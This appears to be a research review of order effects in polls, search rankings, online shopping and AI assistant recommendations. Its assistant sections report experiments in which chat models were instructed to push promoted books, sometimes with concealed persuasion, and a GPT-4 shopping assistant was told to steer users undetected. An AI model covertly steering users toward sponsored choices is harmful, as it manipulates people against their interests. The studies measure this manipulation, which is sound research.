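The poll's actual figures were 57% and 60%. Repetition reduces the share of mismatched answers by the same proportion in both orders, so the equality holds exactly. Kang also shows that the equality holds for a mixture of different kinds of people if it holds for each kind and the same mixture hears each order.

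But repetition fails as a general explanation. It always puts the result for a question asked second between the results the two questions get when each is asked first, so it can't produce the contrast between Gingrich and Dole or the rise in both racial questions. It also implies that order effects should be largest where the two questions' results when asked first are furthest apart. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues checked this in the human data and found a correlation of only 0.04. They also considered a model in which people anchor on their first answer and adjust from it, but that model satisfies the equality only if its bias is equally strong in both orders.

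Wang and Busemeyer argue that standard Bayesian and Markov models, which use ordinary probability, don't generally predict the equality. This supports their model, but some other non-quantum process might still produce the same regularity. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) goes further and questions whether the equality tests for quantum structure at all.

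Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) raise a separate objection in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*. For many questions, people would be expected to repeat their answer even after answering another question in between, but the standard quantum model has trouble combining this with order effects. In the simplified example, a person who said yes to Clinton and then answered the Gore question would have only a 50% chance of saying yes to Clinton again.

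Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested the quantum prediction that a person's answer becomes less certain when a question is repeated after a different one. They asked about one issue, then another, then the first again, using 325 participants and 12 sets of issues, and report that the results supported the prediction. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, instead developed a more general quantum model intended to allow both effects. Kang notes that some general quantum models can violate the QQ equality, so a failed test would rule out the standard version but not quantum models as a whole.

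The equality is thus better supported as a description of opinion polls than as evidence about how people think.

### How common and how general are the effects?

Question order matters less often than famous examples can suggest. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, reviewed two broad searches for unplanned order effects. In a 1971 Detroit survey, Schuman and Presser examined 113 attitude questions that had followed different questions for different respondents. Eight showed significant differences, only two more than chance would produce, and about three looked real. Smith examined 358 questions in the 1988 General Social Survey and judged that six had real effects.

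These results suggest an unexpected effect in about one question in every 40 to 60. Smith thought this rate was probably too low, because the surveys kept closely related questions together in a fixed order, and those are the questions most likely to affect each other. Even so, Kalton and Schuman note that many experiments with closely related questions found no effect.

The distance between the questions may also matter. Some strong effects survived a long series of unrelated questions in between, but a meta-analysis by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues found that such questions generally weaken the effect. Sometimes the effect shows up only in the next question. In one of Smith's studies, questions about feeling alienated from society lowered confidence in the first of 13 institutions on a list but had no significant effect on the other 12.

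Stark, Silber and colleagues ran the largest international test of the classic effects, reported in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2020). They studied two of them, even-handedness and the abortion questions, with 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries, including Japan, Germany and Portugal. For each effect, they proposed a condition that a country would have to meet for it to occur. Both effects appeared in the countries that met the relevant condition, and the strength of the even-handedness effect varied with several features of national culture.

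The abortion effect also appeared in some countries that did not meet the condition for it. Stark and colleagues concluded that neither subtraction nor contrast explained the effect in those countries, and perhaps neither explained it elsewhere. This is much stronger evidence against subtraction than Smith's data from 99 respondents, though it doesn't establish Smith's alternative explanation.

Education did not change the size of either effect, unlike in the Gallup telephone experiments on response order. Satisficing fits the telephone results well but explains even-handedness poorly, because even-handedness requires people to remember their last answer and care about being consistent with it.

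## How does position affect choices from search results, online shops and spoken lists?

Search engines and online shops record both what people open and what they choose, so researchers can separate the effect of position on what people look at from its effect on what they then choose. The people in these studies used search pages, shopping sites and recommendation lists, not AI assistants.

### Two models of clicking

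In the **position-based model**, a person clicks on an item if they look at its place in the list and the item appeals to them:

*chance of a click = chance of looking at the place × chance that the item appeals*

Suppose 90% of shoppers look at the first item in a list and 45% look at the third, and a certain laptop appeals to 20% of the people who see it. In first place, 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of shoppers click on it. In third place, only 9% do. If a laptop in first place and another in third get the same number of clicks, the one in third must be twice as appealing. Gupta (2025) notes in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* that software that learns to rank items from clicks can misclassify items low on the page as irrelevant because they get fewer clicks there.

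In the **cascade model**, the reader starts at the top, judges each item in turn, clicks on the first one that appeals and then stops. This is close to satisficing. Suppose that laptop A appeals to 50% of readers, B to 40% and C to 30%, and that liking one has no bearing on liking another:

| | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on A | 50% | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21% |
| Clicks on B | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% |
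| Clicks on C | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9% | 30% |
| No click | 21% | 21% |

B is second in both orders, but its share is 8 points higher when the weaker laptop C is above it, because fewer readers stop before reaching B. Under the position-based model, B would get the same share in both orders.

Real readers fit neither model exactly. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of 29 students as they used Google to answer ten questions. On average, the students read from top to bottom and looked at more results above the one they clicked than below it, as the cascade model predicts. But in 57% of the cases where they clicked on the first result, they had already looked at the second. Before clicking on the fifth result, they had looked at the first only 55% of the time. The eye tracker missed some glances, but probably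 too few to explain these figures.

Shoppers also move back up a list. In a shopping experiment reported in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (Fong, Natan and Pantle, 2024), 62% of the searches with more than one click included a return to a product higher on the page.

### Moving search results and recommendations

In a second experiment, Joachims and colleagues changed the order of Google's results without any of the students suspecting it. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order.

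The students who saw reversed pages looked at significantly more results. They clicked less often overall, and the average position of the results they clicked on was 4.03, compared with 2.66 for the normal order. They had evidently noticed that the top results were poor. This is a problem for the position-based model, which assumes that the chance of looking at a position doesn't depend on the results in other positions.

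But they did not fully make up for the reversal. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) cites two experiments with reversed search results, one of them by Joachims's group. In both, the top result still drew more clicks than the bottom one, with 15% versus 5% in the Joachims experiment and 40% versus 10% in the other.

With Google's normal order, students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first much more. The swapped pages made it possible to test whether this was because the first result was better. Joachims and colleagues concluded that people favoured highly ranked links even over more relevant ones they had also looked at, and called this *trust bias*. The evidence is thin, because only 16 people in the second experiment produced usable eye-tracking data, five of them with swapped pages.

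Collins and colleagues had far more data. They studied a service that recommended research articles, in lists of six, to users of the digital library Sowiport and the reference manager JabRef. Over five months it delivered about ten million recommendations, roughly half of them in shuffled lists. If position made no difference, each place in a shuffled list would get about the same share of clicks:

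| | Expected click rate | Click rate in first place | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sowiport | 0.123% | 0.189% | 53% |
| JabRef | 0.683% | 1.276% | 87% |

The relative increases are large, but in percentage points they are only 0.07 and 0.59, because hardly anyone clicked on these recommendations at all.

Clicks also depended on relevance. The article that Sowiport rated most relevant got on average 29% more clicks than other articles shuffled into the same position. Articles picked at random from the whole library got almost no clicks. Collins and colleagues also cite a small user study in which the order of recommendations had no effect, so position bias is not inevitable when people examine a list closely.

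### Opening a page and buying

A click on a search result costs nothing, whereas a hotel booking costs real money. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia. In about a third of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order, so a hotel's place had nothing to do with its quality. The table compares hotels in the first 20 places with hotels from place 21 down, in percentage points:

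| Place | Difference in clicks | Difference in purchases after a click |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | +6.2 | 0.0 |
| 6 to 10 | +2.7 | −0.1 |
| 11 to 15 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 16 to 20 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

Hotels near the top got more clicks and therefore more bookings. But once a shopper had opened a hotel's page, the hotel's place in the list made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. This estimate is fairly precise, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way for the top five places, compared with an overall booking rate of about 7% of clicks.

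When Expedia used its normal ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click, most likely because Expedia put better hotels there. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates the average position effect at $1.92. Ursu cites earlier estimates of up to $35, which were made without random rankings.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking, so the 6.2 points may not apply to everyone who visits the site. Hotels were placed at random, but shoppers chose which ones to open. Someone who opens the 25th hotel may therefore be more determined to book than someone who opens the first, which could hide a direct effect of position on buying.

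A smaller experiment measured final choices by asking 858 adults in Israel to choose a hotel for a weekend in Tel Aviv from a simulated booking site. The site listed ten similar four-star hotels in one of ten orders. Across these orders, each hotel appeared once in every place, an example of *counterbalancing*. If position had no effect, each place would have received 10% of the choices. The first three places received about 13% each, while the fifth and sixth received 6.0% and 6.6%. Hotels near the bottom were also chosen more often than those in the middle, so the list produced both primacy and recency effects.

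Afterwards, participants said they had chosen based on photos, prices and reviews, and nobody mentioned position. They also opened the pages of hotels in the middle of the list less often. People chose a hotel 21% of the time if they had opened its page and 3.5% if they had not. This fits Ursu's finding that position affects choices largely by determining what people examine. The recency effect may reflect the short list, since people can easily reach the end of ten hotels. Nobody in this experiment paid for a room, so it is weaker evidence about real purchases than the Expedia data.

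### Trust in rank and inattention

Choosing the top item can be reasonable. Suppose a traveller is comparing two hotels that look equally good to her, and the site puts the better one first 70% of the time. If she takes the top hotel, she gets the better one 70% of the time, compared with 50% if she tosses a coin. If the site had shuffled the hotels, taking the top one would be as good as tossing a coin. She loses out only when her trust in the ranking makes her pass over a hotel she could have seen was better.

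A person might also choose the top hotel because looking further takes effort, or because they never noticed the others. These reasons produce the same clicks as trust in the ranking. But people who rely on the ranking should stop favouring the top hotel when they learn that the order is random, while people who don't want to scroll will still favour it.

Shuffling the list in secret can't separate the effect of search effort from that of trust in the ranking, because shoppers may go on trusting an order that no longer means anything. Ursu tried to separate them using advertisements for discounted rooms in unnamed hotels. Expedia often put one of these in fifth place, which pushed the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth place on the screen. The hotel's rank was still fifth, so trust in the ranking should not have changed. Its chance of a click fell by about 2 percentage points, which Ursu attributes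 to the extra effort of searching further down. The test assumes that shoppers didn't count the advertisement as part of the ranking. Some may also have clicked on the advertisement instead of the hotel, but the data don't show whether they did.

Fong and colleagues ran a more direct test with 961 people. Participants chose one of ten products in each of ten rounds. Each product was worth the sum of two bonuses, one visible in the list and one hidden until the participant opened the product. Opening a product cost one point, and 400 points were worth $1. The list was either random or roughly sorted by the hidden bonus, from highest to lowest. Some participants with random lists knew that the order was random.

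To compare the groups, the researchers worked out how much visible bonus would offset a move one place down the list:

| Order of products | Did participants know how the list was ordered? | Effect of one place, in bonus points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 0.30 |
| Random | No | 0.30 |
| Roughly best first | No | 0.55 |

People favoured the top items even when they knew the order meant nothing, so part of the effect must come from effort or attention. In the sorted lists, the rest of the effect (0.25 points, a little under half) came from people learning to trust the order during the experiment. That trust helped them earn more than people with random lists.

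The two random groups behaved alike, which suggests that people had little trust in the order of the list when the task was unfamiliar. They might well have had more on a site they had used for years. In a second study, Fong and colleagues switched from sorted lists to random ones partway through without telling participants. Participants continued to favour the top more strongly than people who knew the order was random, and took several rounds to adjust. A shop that briefly shuffles its products without telling customers may therefore mistake their lingering trust in the usual order for inattention.

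The difference affects how much harm a shop can do by promoting the wrong products. Fong and colleagues used their results to simulate a shop that moves the worst products for its customers into the top two places. A model that treated the whole position effect as effort predicted that customers would lose 3.3% of their benefit from shopping. A model in which customers gradually learned to distrust the top places predicted a loss of 0.84%. This learning gives customers some protection in the long run, but only if they can find out that the products they bought were poor.

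### Search rankings and opinions

Search results can also influence what people believe. The best-known evidence is a 2015 study in which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters search results ranked in favour of one candidate. The rankings shifted these voters' preferences by 20%, according to *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues, 2024). Researchers call this the *search engine manipulation effect*.

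Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tested whether the order of search results alone could explain changes in people's opinions. They preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants had only mild opinions on the topic they were given, such as whether zoos should exist. Every results page was balanced overall between the two sides, but its ranking favoured one side, with one of three levels of bias. Opinions changed by similar amounts at all three levels.

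A further analysis pointed to *exposure*, meaning how much people read from each side. Participants tended to move towards the majority view among the results they examined. If a page lists five results in favour followed by five against, someone who opens the top four reads only arguments in favour. If the two sides alternate, the same person reads two of each. Someone who opens all ten reads five of each in either order. Ranking could therefore change the opinions of people who read only the top of the page, while making little difference to those who read most of it.

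This could reconcile the two studies if Epstein and Robertson's voters read mostly one side and Draws and colleagues' participants read both, but it remains a hypothesis. If participants in the later study had read only the top results, the ranking would have changed what they read, and their opinions should have shifted. That study may also have been too small to detect a modest shift, and choosing a candidate is different from forming a view about zoos.

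The link between reading and opinion was also an exploratory finding, outside the planned test. People chose which results to open, so those already leaning towards one side may have read more articles supporting it. An experiment could test whether reading affects opinion by randomly assigning people a set of articles and, separately, the order in which they read them.

### Spoken lists

People listening to a list can't look back at earlier options or skip to the end. Respondents in telephone polls tend to favour the last option they hear, but there is little evidence on whether voice assistants produce the same effect. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people paid most attention to the first and last answers from a voice system. They add that nobody yet knows whether the order of spoken answers affects people's opinions.

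Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) suggest that a listener might take in only the first few sentences and form a conclusion from those, which would favour the first option instead. This could happen because most sighted people find listening harder than reading and recall less of what they hear. Eye tracking can't measure attention to speech, so Ji and colleagues propose recording brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. They have reported only preliminary laboratory results.

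Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues have designed an experiment to test how the order and balance of spoken passages affect opinions, but have not reported results. They plan to recruit 400 people, each of whom would hear four computer-read passages of fewer than 30 words on a debated topic. Two of the four conditions would have equal numbers of passages for and against, arranged differently, and the other two would have more passages from one side. This would help to separate the effect of order from the effect of hearing more from one side. Participants would give their opinion before and after listening, then try to put written copies of the passages in the order they heard them. Because the experiment concerns opinions, it would not show which of three laptops people would buy after hearing them listed.

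The largest recent study involving speech compared the order of two media. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, gave 483 people a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on the same controversial topic. About half saw the search page first, and the others heard the podcast first. The researchers report that opinions changed more when the podcast came first, but their own figures do not support this:

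| Change in opinion | Podcast first | Search page first |
|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 17.7% | 15.4% |
| Grew stronger | 24.3% | 25.8% |
| Grew weaker | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Did not change | 41.6% | 41.2% |

The claim rests on a statistically significant difference between the groups' opinions before they had read or heard anything, which the order could not have caused. The tests of whether order affected later changes in opinion were not significant. Even a clear result would not have separated the effect of order from the differences between reading and listening.

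## How much does the order of an assistant's recommendations change what people choose?

Very few experiments with people have directly tested how the order of an assistant's recommendations affects choice. The closest is the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where first place in a chat assistant's list had a modest effect and the assistant's arguments had a much larger one. Other studies show that assistants can steer shoppers, but those studies changed the products or the wording along with the order.

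### The e-book experiment

The participants were 2,012 people in the United States who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles, priced between $2.99 and $10, and expected to receive it after the study. (Logistical problems later forced the researchers to pay out the price of the book instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

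Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. When someone asked the assistant for a kind of book, the software found the five most relevant titles, picked one at random to promote, and put it first in a swipeable row. The search page listed ten titles at a time, and the software moved two random ones to the top. Only participants in the condition with labels knew about the promotion.

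Each of the five conditions had about 400 participants:

| Condition | How the system promoted books | Share choosing a promoted book | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | Top two places on each page | 22.4% | 18.3 to 26.5 |
| Chat, placement only | First place, neutral description | 26.8% | 22.5 to 31.2 |
| Chat, persuasion | First place, and the model argued for the book | 61.2% | 56.4 to 65.9 |
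| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 50.6 to 60.4 |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | First place, and the model argued subtly | 40.7% | 35.9 to 45.5 |

If promotion had no influence, about 20% of people would choose the promoted book, even if some books were much more popular than others. Suppose 60% of people want one of the five books and 10% want each of the others. The software promotes the favourite a fifth of the time and one of the others the rest of the time, so the average share of people choosing the promoted book is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

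### What first place was worth

In the chat with neutral descriptions, 108 of 403 people (27%) chose a promoted book, about 7 percentage points above the chance rate. Luck alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand experiments, so people using a chat assistant did show some primacy.

First place drew 26.8% of choices. The four later places shared the other 73.2%, or 18.3% each on average, so the simple measure of the order effect is 26.8 − 18.3 = 8.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 14 points. This calculation treats each person as choosing from a single row of five books. The ratio is a better guide for people who asked for several rows. A book in first place drew about one and a half times as many choices as a book in a later place.

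An effect of this size could occur even if most people ignored position. If 8.5% of participants took the first book without considering the others, and everyone else ignored position, the first book would get 8.5% + 0.2 × 91.5% = 26.8% of choices. The first book's share was about a third higher than under an even split, which is close to the gain for the top three hotels on the simulated Tel Aviv booking site.

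Whether first place matters more in a chat than on a search page is much less certain. The chat figure was 4.4 points higher, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −2 to +10 points, so chat may add nothing to the effect of placement or as much as 10 points. Salvi and colleagues planned the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily miss one of 4. They conclude that a chat interface by itself gives little more leverage than search does, which is a reasonable reading of the estimate but a stronger claim than the interval supports.

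Even a clear difference between chat and search would have been hard to attribute to conversation, because the lists also differed. The chat showed five books at a time and promoted one, while the search page showed ten and promoted two. People swiped through the chat's list and scrolled through the search results. A fair test would need lists of the same length and layout.

Promoted books made up a fifth of the titles in every condition, and the software never showed a book twice in a session, so a title could not be promoted in one list and unpromoted in the next. Placement may still have changed how many people looked at a promoted book, since someone who never swiped past the start of the row would have seen the promoted title and perhaps little else. Salvi and colleagues do not report which books people looked at, so the 7-point difference could come from people who missed the later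 books, from people who saw all five and trusted the assistant's order, or from both.

No group of chat users saw the promoted book in a random position. Such a group would have tested the 20% benchmark, which is right in theory because the promoted book was chosen at random. It would also have helped to rule out influence from the model's own messages. The row showed each book's catalogue description, but the instructions allowed the model to mention particular titles in its reply. The model could also see which book was promoted, though the instructions told it to ignore this.

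Results for the five models give a small reason to worry about those messages. In the placement-only condition, 37.5% of people using Claude Opus 4.5 chose a promoted book, compared with 28.7% for GPT-5.2, 25.9% for DeepSeek v3.2, and 21.0% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 235B. Only about 80 people used each model, so each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, and none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If a larger study found the same spread, position alone could not explain it, because all five assistants put the promoted book first. However, a language analysis found almost no difference in how the models described promoted and other books in this condition.

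The best current estimate for people using an assistant is therefore a gain of about 7 points over an even split, in a list of five inexpensive books with neutral descriptions. It may not carry over to other products, since these were regular readers choosing among unfamiliar or half-familiar titles, with little to lose from a poor choice.

### When the assistant also argues

In the persuasion condition, the promoted book was again first in a row of five, but the researchers told the model to make it much more attractive than the others. The placement-only group saw the book in the same position, so the 34.4-point difference between the two groups, about five times the gain from placement alone, comes from what the model wrote.

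The models wrote an average of 67 more words about a promoted book than about each of the others. They were also 65 points more likely to tie it to the reader's stated tastes, for example by writing "since you loved" and naming a novel. Descriptions of unpromoted books were 55 points more likely to include caveats and discouraging remarks, and 42 points more likely to be flat and give no reason for interest.

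Talking down the alternatives was more strongly correlated with success than praise was. Across the three persuasion conditions, conversations in which the model attached caveats to every unpromoted book and to no promoted one ended with a promoted choice about 21 percentage points more often than conversations in which it treated all the books alike in this respect. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personal appeals. These are only correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. For example, the model may have been more enthusiastic when a reader already liked the promoted book. Superlatives were not correlated with success, probably because the models used them for nearly every promoted book.

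An assistant can also talk down the alternatives without being told to sell. For example, it might write a paragraph about the first laptop and only a line about the third, with a warning about the third's battery. Any resulting preference for the first laptop could easily be mistaken for an order effect.

Telling the model to hide its intent weakened the effect but did not remove it. The instructions asked for descriptions of similar length, but those of promoted books were still 29 words longer. The share of people choosing a promoted book fell to 40.7%, still 13.8 points higher than with placement alone.

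Disclosure made less difference. When participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted one, 55.5% still chose a promoted book. This was 5.7 points lower than in the group without labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1, so labels could have a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The two groups also took part about three weeks apart, though the researchers recruited them in the same way.

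The model still argued for the labelled books, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, so the experiment tested labels as a defence against persuasion. No participant saw a labelled book listed first with a neutral description, so it is unknown whether a label would cancel the advantage of being listed first.

### What people noticed and what they kept

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The researchers scored each person by the share of the books they named that really were promoted, and gave a zero to anyone who had noticed nothing. They also offered everyone $1 in place of the book, and repeated the offer after revealing which books the system had promoted:

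| Condition | Noticed any bias | Average detection score | Kept the book at first | Kept the book after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement only | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

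Almost nobody detected placement. About one chat user in nine reported some bias, but only 37.6% of the books those 43 people named were promoted ones, compared with 20% from guessing. People who noticed persuasion usually identified the right book (a score of 80.1%). One reason for the difference is that users can see an argument on the screen, but a user who sees only one order has nothing to compare it with. Similarly, nobody on the simulated hotel site mentioned position as a reason for their choice.

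The $1 offer tested whether people valued the book they had picked. Before the reveal, willingness to take the dollar did not differ significantly between any two conditions. Salvi and colleagues infer that persuasion produced real conviction, since people who had merely gone along with the model would have been readier to take the cash. But the test is coarse, because most participants didn't value their book highly to begin with. About two thirds in every condition preferred the dollar.

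Few people changed their choice after learning about the promotion. In the chat with placement only, 14 of the 403 people switched from the book to the money and one switched the other way, a net fall of 3.2 points in the share choosing the book. With persuasion, the fall was about 5 points, whether or not the books had been labeled. The search group's fall of 1.2 points was small enough to be chance. The 2-point difference between the search group and the placement-only chat is also within the range of chance, so these results don't show that people resent placement in a chat more than on a search page.

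These percentages also cover everyone in each condition, including the 73% of placement-only chat users who had chosen an unpromoted book and had little reason to feel misled. The reveal described the study as research on AI manipulation, which may have put some people off the study as a whole.

### Steering experiments that changed more than order

Two earlier experiments also found that assistants can change what people choose, but neither can show how much of the change came from order.

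In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants talked to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 and then made a hypothetical choice between two products. The researchers instructed the assistant to ask about participants' preferences and subtly steer them towards one product without lying. They varied which product it favoured, and estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other product if the assistant had favoured it instead. Participants also rated a product as 19% more attractive when the assistant favoured it.

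The steering worked better on the roughly 39% of participants who did not notice it, but it also had a significant effect on those who did. That fits the weak effect of disclosure in the e-book experiment, where people could know the assistant was selling something and still find its reasons convincing.

The 36% figure measures the effect of a whole conversation, in which the assistant could choose which product to mention first, which features to ask about, how long to spend on each product and what to say in its favour. Reversing the steering reversed all of these together. Position may have had some effect, but probably a minor one, because there were only two products and the assistant was arguing for one of them.

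In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget.

People who used an assistant spent more than those who used search. The increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at over one euro on average. The products they chose did not have better user ratings, which Zac and Gal used as a measure of quality. Participants also found the task harder with the assistants and trusted them less than ordinary search, so greater trust can't explain the higher spending.

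Zac and Gal give two other explanations. The first is that Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, whereas the assistants drew attention to established brands, which often cost more. The second is that the customised assistant used slightly warmer language. The first explanation involves ranking, but it is mainly about which products people saw. If an assistant shows three expensive T-shirts and a search page shows three cheap ones, shoppers will spend more with the assistant whatever order it lists them in. To measure an order effect, both groups would need to see the same three T-shirts in different orders.

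### Experiments that vary order around an AI answer

No published experiment appears to have shuffled several products recommended in a chat reply, kept every description the same, and recorded which one people chose. The placement condition in the e-book experiment comes closest, because which book came first was randomised. Two studies from 2026 randomised or controlled other kinds of order.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the placement of advertisements in an assistant's replies. It matched an advertisement to each of 258 conversations and made four versions of every reply, with the advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The answer stayed the same, and the advertisement changed only slightly, where needed to read naturally. People compared the versions two at a time, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and answered six questions about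 each pair, producing 18,576 judgments.

Positions that made the advertisement easier to notice tended to be less popular overall. Labelling the advertisement shifted people's preferences towards putting it at the end. Advertisers and users may therefore want different positions, and the best position for users depends on whether they can tell it is an advertisement.

These judgments show which order people like, not how order affects their choices. The participants saw two versions side by side, while a real user sees one. They also answered a hypothetical question about which advertisement they would click if they had to click one. Someone might dislike an advertisement at the top of a reply and still be more likely to click it there. Each reply also contained only one advertisement, so products did not compete for first place.

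In the second study, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the order of information about a single product. The researchers showed 278 people the Amazon descriptions of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. For each product, participants then saw individual customer reviews either before or after an AI summary of reviews. The reviews and the summary could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes disagreed. After each step, participants rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend.

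The AI summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Wang and colleagues attribute this to *anchoring*, in which a first impression keeps later judgments close to it. They found that only the reviews could dislodge an impression people had already formed. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced their judgments more.

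Part of this pattern might have a simpler explanation than anchoring. When the two sources agree, a summary adds little after the reviews, but reviews can still add details after a summary. The summary would therefore have less influence when read second. This explains less when the sources conflict, because the summary then contains something new.

This suggests that when a shopper asks an assistant before reading reviews, the assistant's view of a product has an early advantage that the reviews can partly undo. It doesn't show whether the first of three laptops in a reply has an advantage over the other two. Halbauer, Jacob and Klarmann (2022) ran six experiments on brand order in voice shopping, with more than 1,000 participants, but they studied smart speakers presenting products one after another, not open-ended conversations.

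### From recommendation to purchase

All of these experiments asked people to choose or judge on the spot. In ordinary use, most people who get a recommendation don't look at the product straight away. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) followed members of a consumer panel who had agreed to share their conversations with assistants and their later web browsing. Among people who had not visited a store in the previous week, 2.07 of every 100 answers that named a specific product from that store led to a visit to the product's page within a day. The rate in earlier weeks was 0.02 per 100.

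On days when users opened a product page at the store, 44% viewed a product the assistant had named in its answer to them. When the researchers compared those views with a similar answer given to someone else, the match rate fell to 1.5%. The study is observational and comes from a company, Scrunch AI, but shared tastes or popular products alone can't easily explain a gap this large.

Order effects would be hard to detect in everyday use because few answers lead to a visit. Suppose an assistant names two laptops, 2 of every 100 answers lead to a visit to one of them, and being named first raises a laptop's share of those visits from 50% to 60%. That laptop would gain only 0.2 visits per 100 answers. The gain is substantial for the laptop's maker, but a researcher would need a very large number of conversations to detect it.

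Iannelli and Ai suggest randomising which of several suitable products an assistant names, then measuring the visits that follow. A small change to that design, randomising the order of the same products instead, would measure how position affects people with real money to spend. Iannelli and Ai found no detectable difference in visits between answers that named one product and answers that named several, so an assistant could probably list all the products in every reply without losing many of the visits the experiment would count.

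## Does the order of questions in a conversation change the recommendation or the choice?

The order of the assistant's questions can change what the user says she wants, and earlier turns can change what the assistant tells her. The best evidence for the first effect comes from shops that don't use chatbots, and for the second from tests of models without real users.

### Customising suits and cars

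Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010), in *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, ran three field experiments on people designing custom-made suits or configuring cars. Buyers chose one feature at a time, and the seller suggested a default option. Changing the order of the features changed how often people accepted the default, which changed the design of the suits and both the design and the price of the cars.

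*Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), an earlier conference paper on this research, describes the design. One group went through the features from those with the most options to those with the fewest, and the other group went in the reverse order. Buyers could go back and change any choice, so the order should have made no difference to someone with settled tastes.

The proposed explanation is mental fatigue. Comparing options takes effort, and people use that effort as if few decisions remained. Those who start with long menus therefore have little energy left for later features and accept the default even when there are only a few options. Those who start with short menus should show little of this fatigue, even when they reach the long ones.

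Suppose a laptop maker offers 30 case colours, ten keyboards and three warranties, and preselects a $200 warranty. If the warranty question comes last, more buyers should keep that option. But if the maker had preselected "no warranty", the same order would reduce spending. The effect of order on spending depends on the default, so a seller has to choose the two together. The rise in accepted defaults doesn't prove that people were mentally exhausted, since bored or hurried buyers would behave in much the same way.

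The order of decisions can also affect how much people buy and how much they search. *The effect of decision order on purchase quantity decisions* (2010) reports that people buy more when they choose a flavour or brand before a size. The effect was weaker when they explicitly considered putting off the decision. *How does the order of choices affect consumer decisions?* (2012) describes research by Jonathan Levav, Nicholas Reinholtz and Claire Lin on people who shop for several things together, such as a flight, a hotel and a rental car. People searched more when they moved from the product with the fewest options to the one with the most.

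A chat assistant usually asks a few open questions instead of presenting long menus, so its users may tire less. But it still sets defaults, for example when it writes "I'll assume 16 GB of memory is enough". If the fatigue explanation is right, users are likely to accept more of these assumptions after a long series of difficult questions.

### Query theory

In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed a different explanation for order effects. According to their *query theory*, people often have no ready-made preference and work one out by asking themselves questions, one at a time. Someone deciding what a mug is worth might think of reasons to own it, and then of reasons not to. People think of more reasons in answer to the earlier question, and these make it harder to think of others afterwards, so their final judgment leans towards whichever side they considered first.

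Researchers first proposed the theory to explain the *endowment effect*, in which people demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. According to the theory, owners think first of reasons to have the object, while buyers think first of reasons not to. Researchers test this by asking people to list their thoughts as they occur. When they told people to start with the side they would normally consider second, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared.

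An assistant could unintentionally have a similar effect. Suppose a user is wondering whether to replace a three-year-old laptop. The assistant could ask what annoys her about it and then what it still does well, or ask these questions in reverse order. Query theory predicts that she is more likely to buy a new one if the complaints come first. Fatigue would not explain this difference, because both orders take about the same effort.

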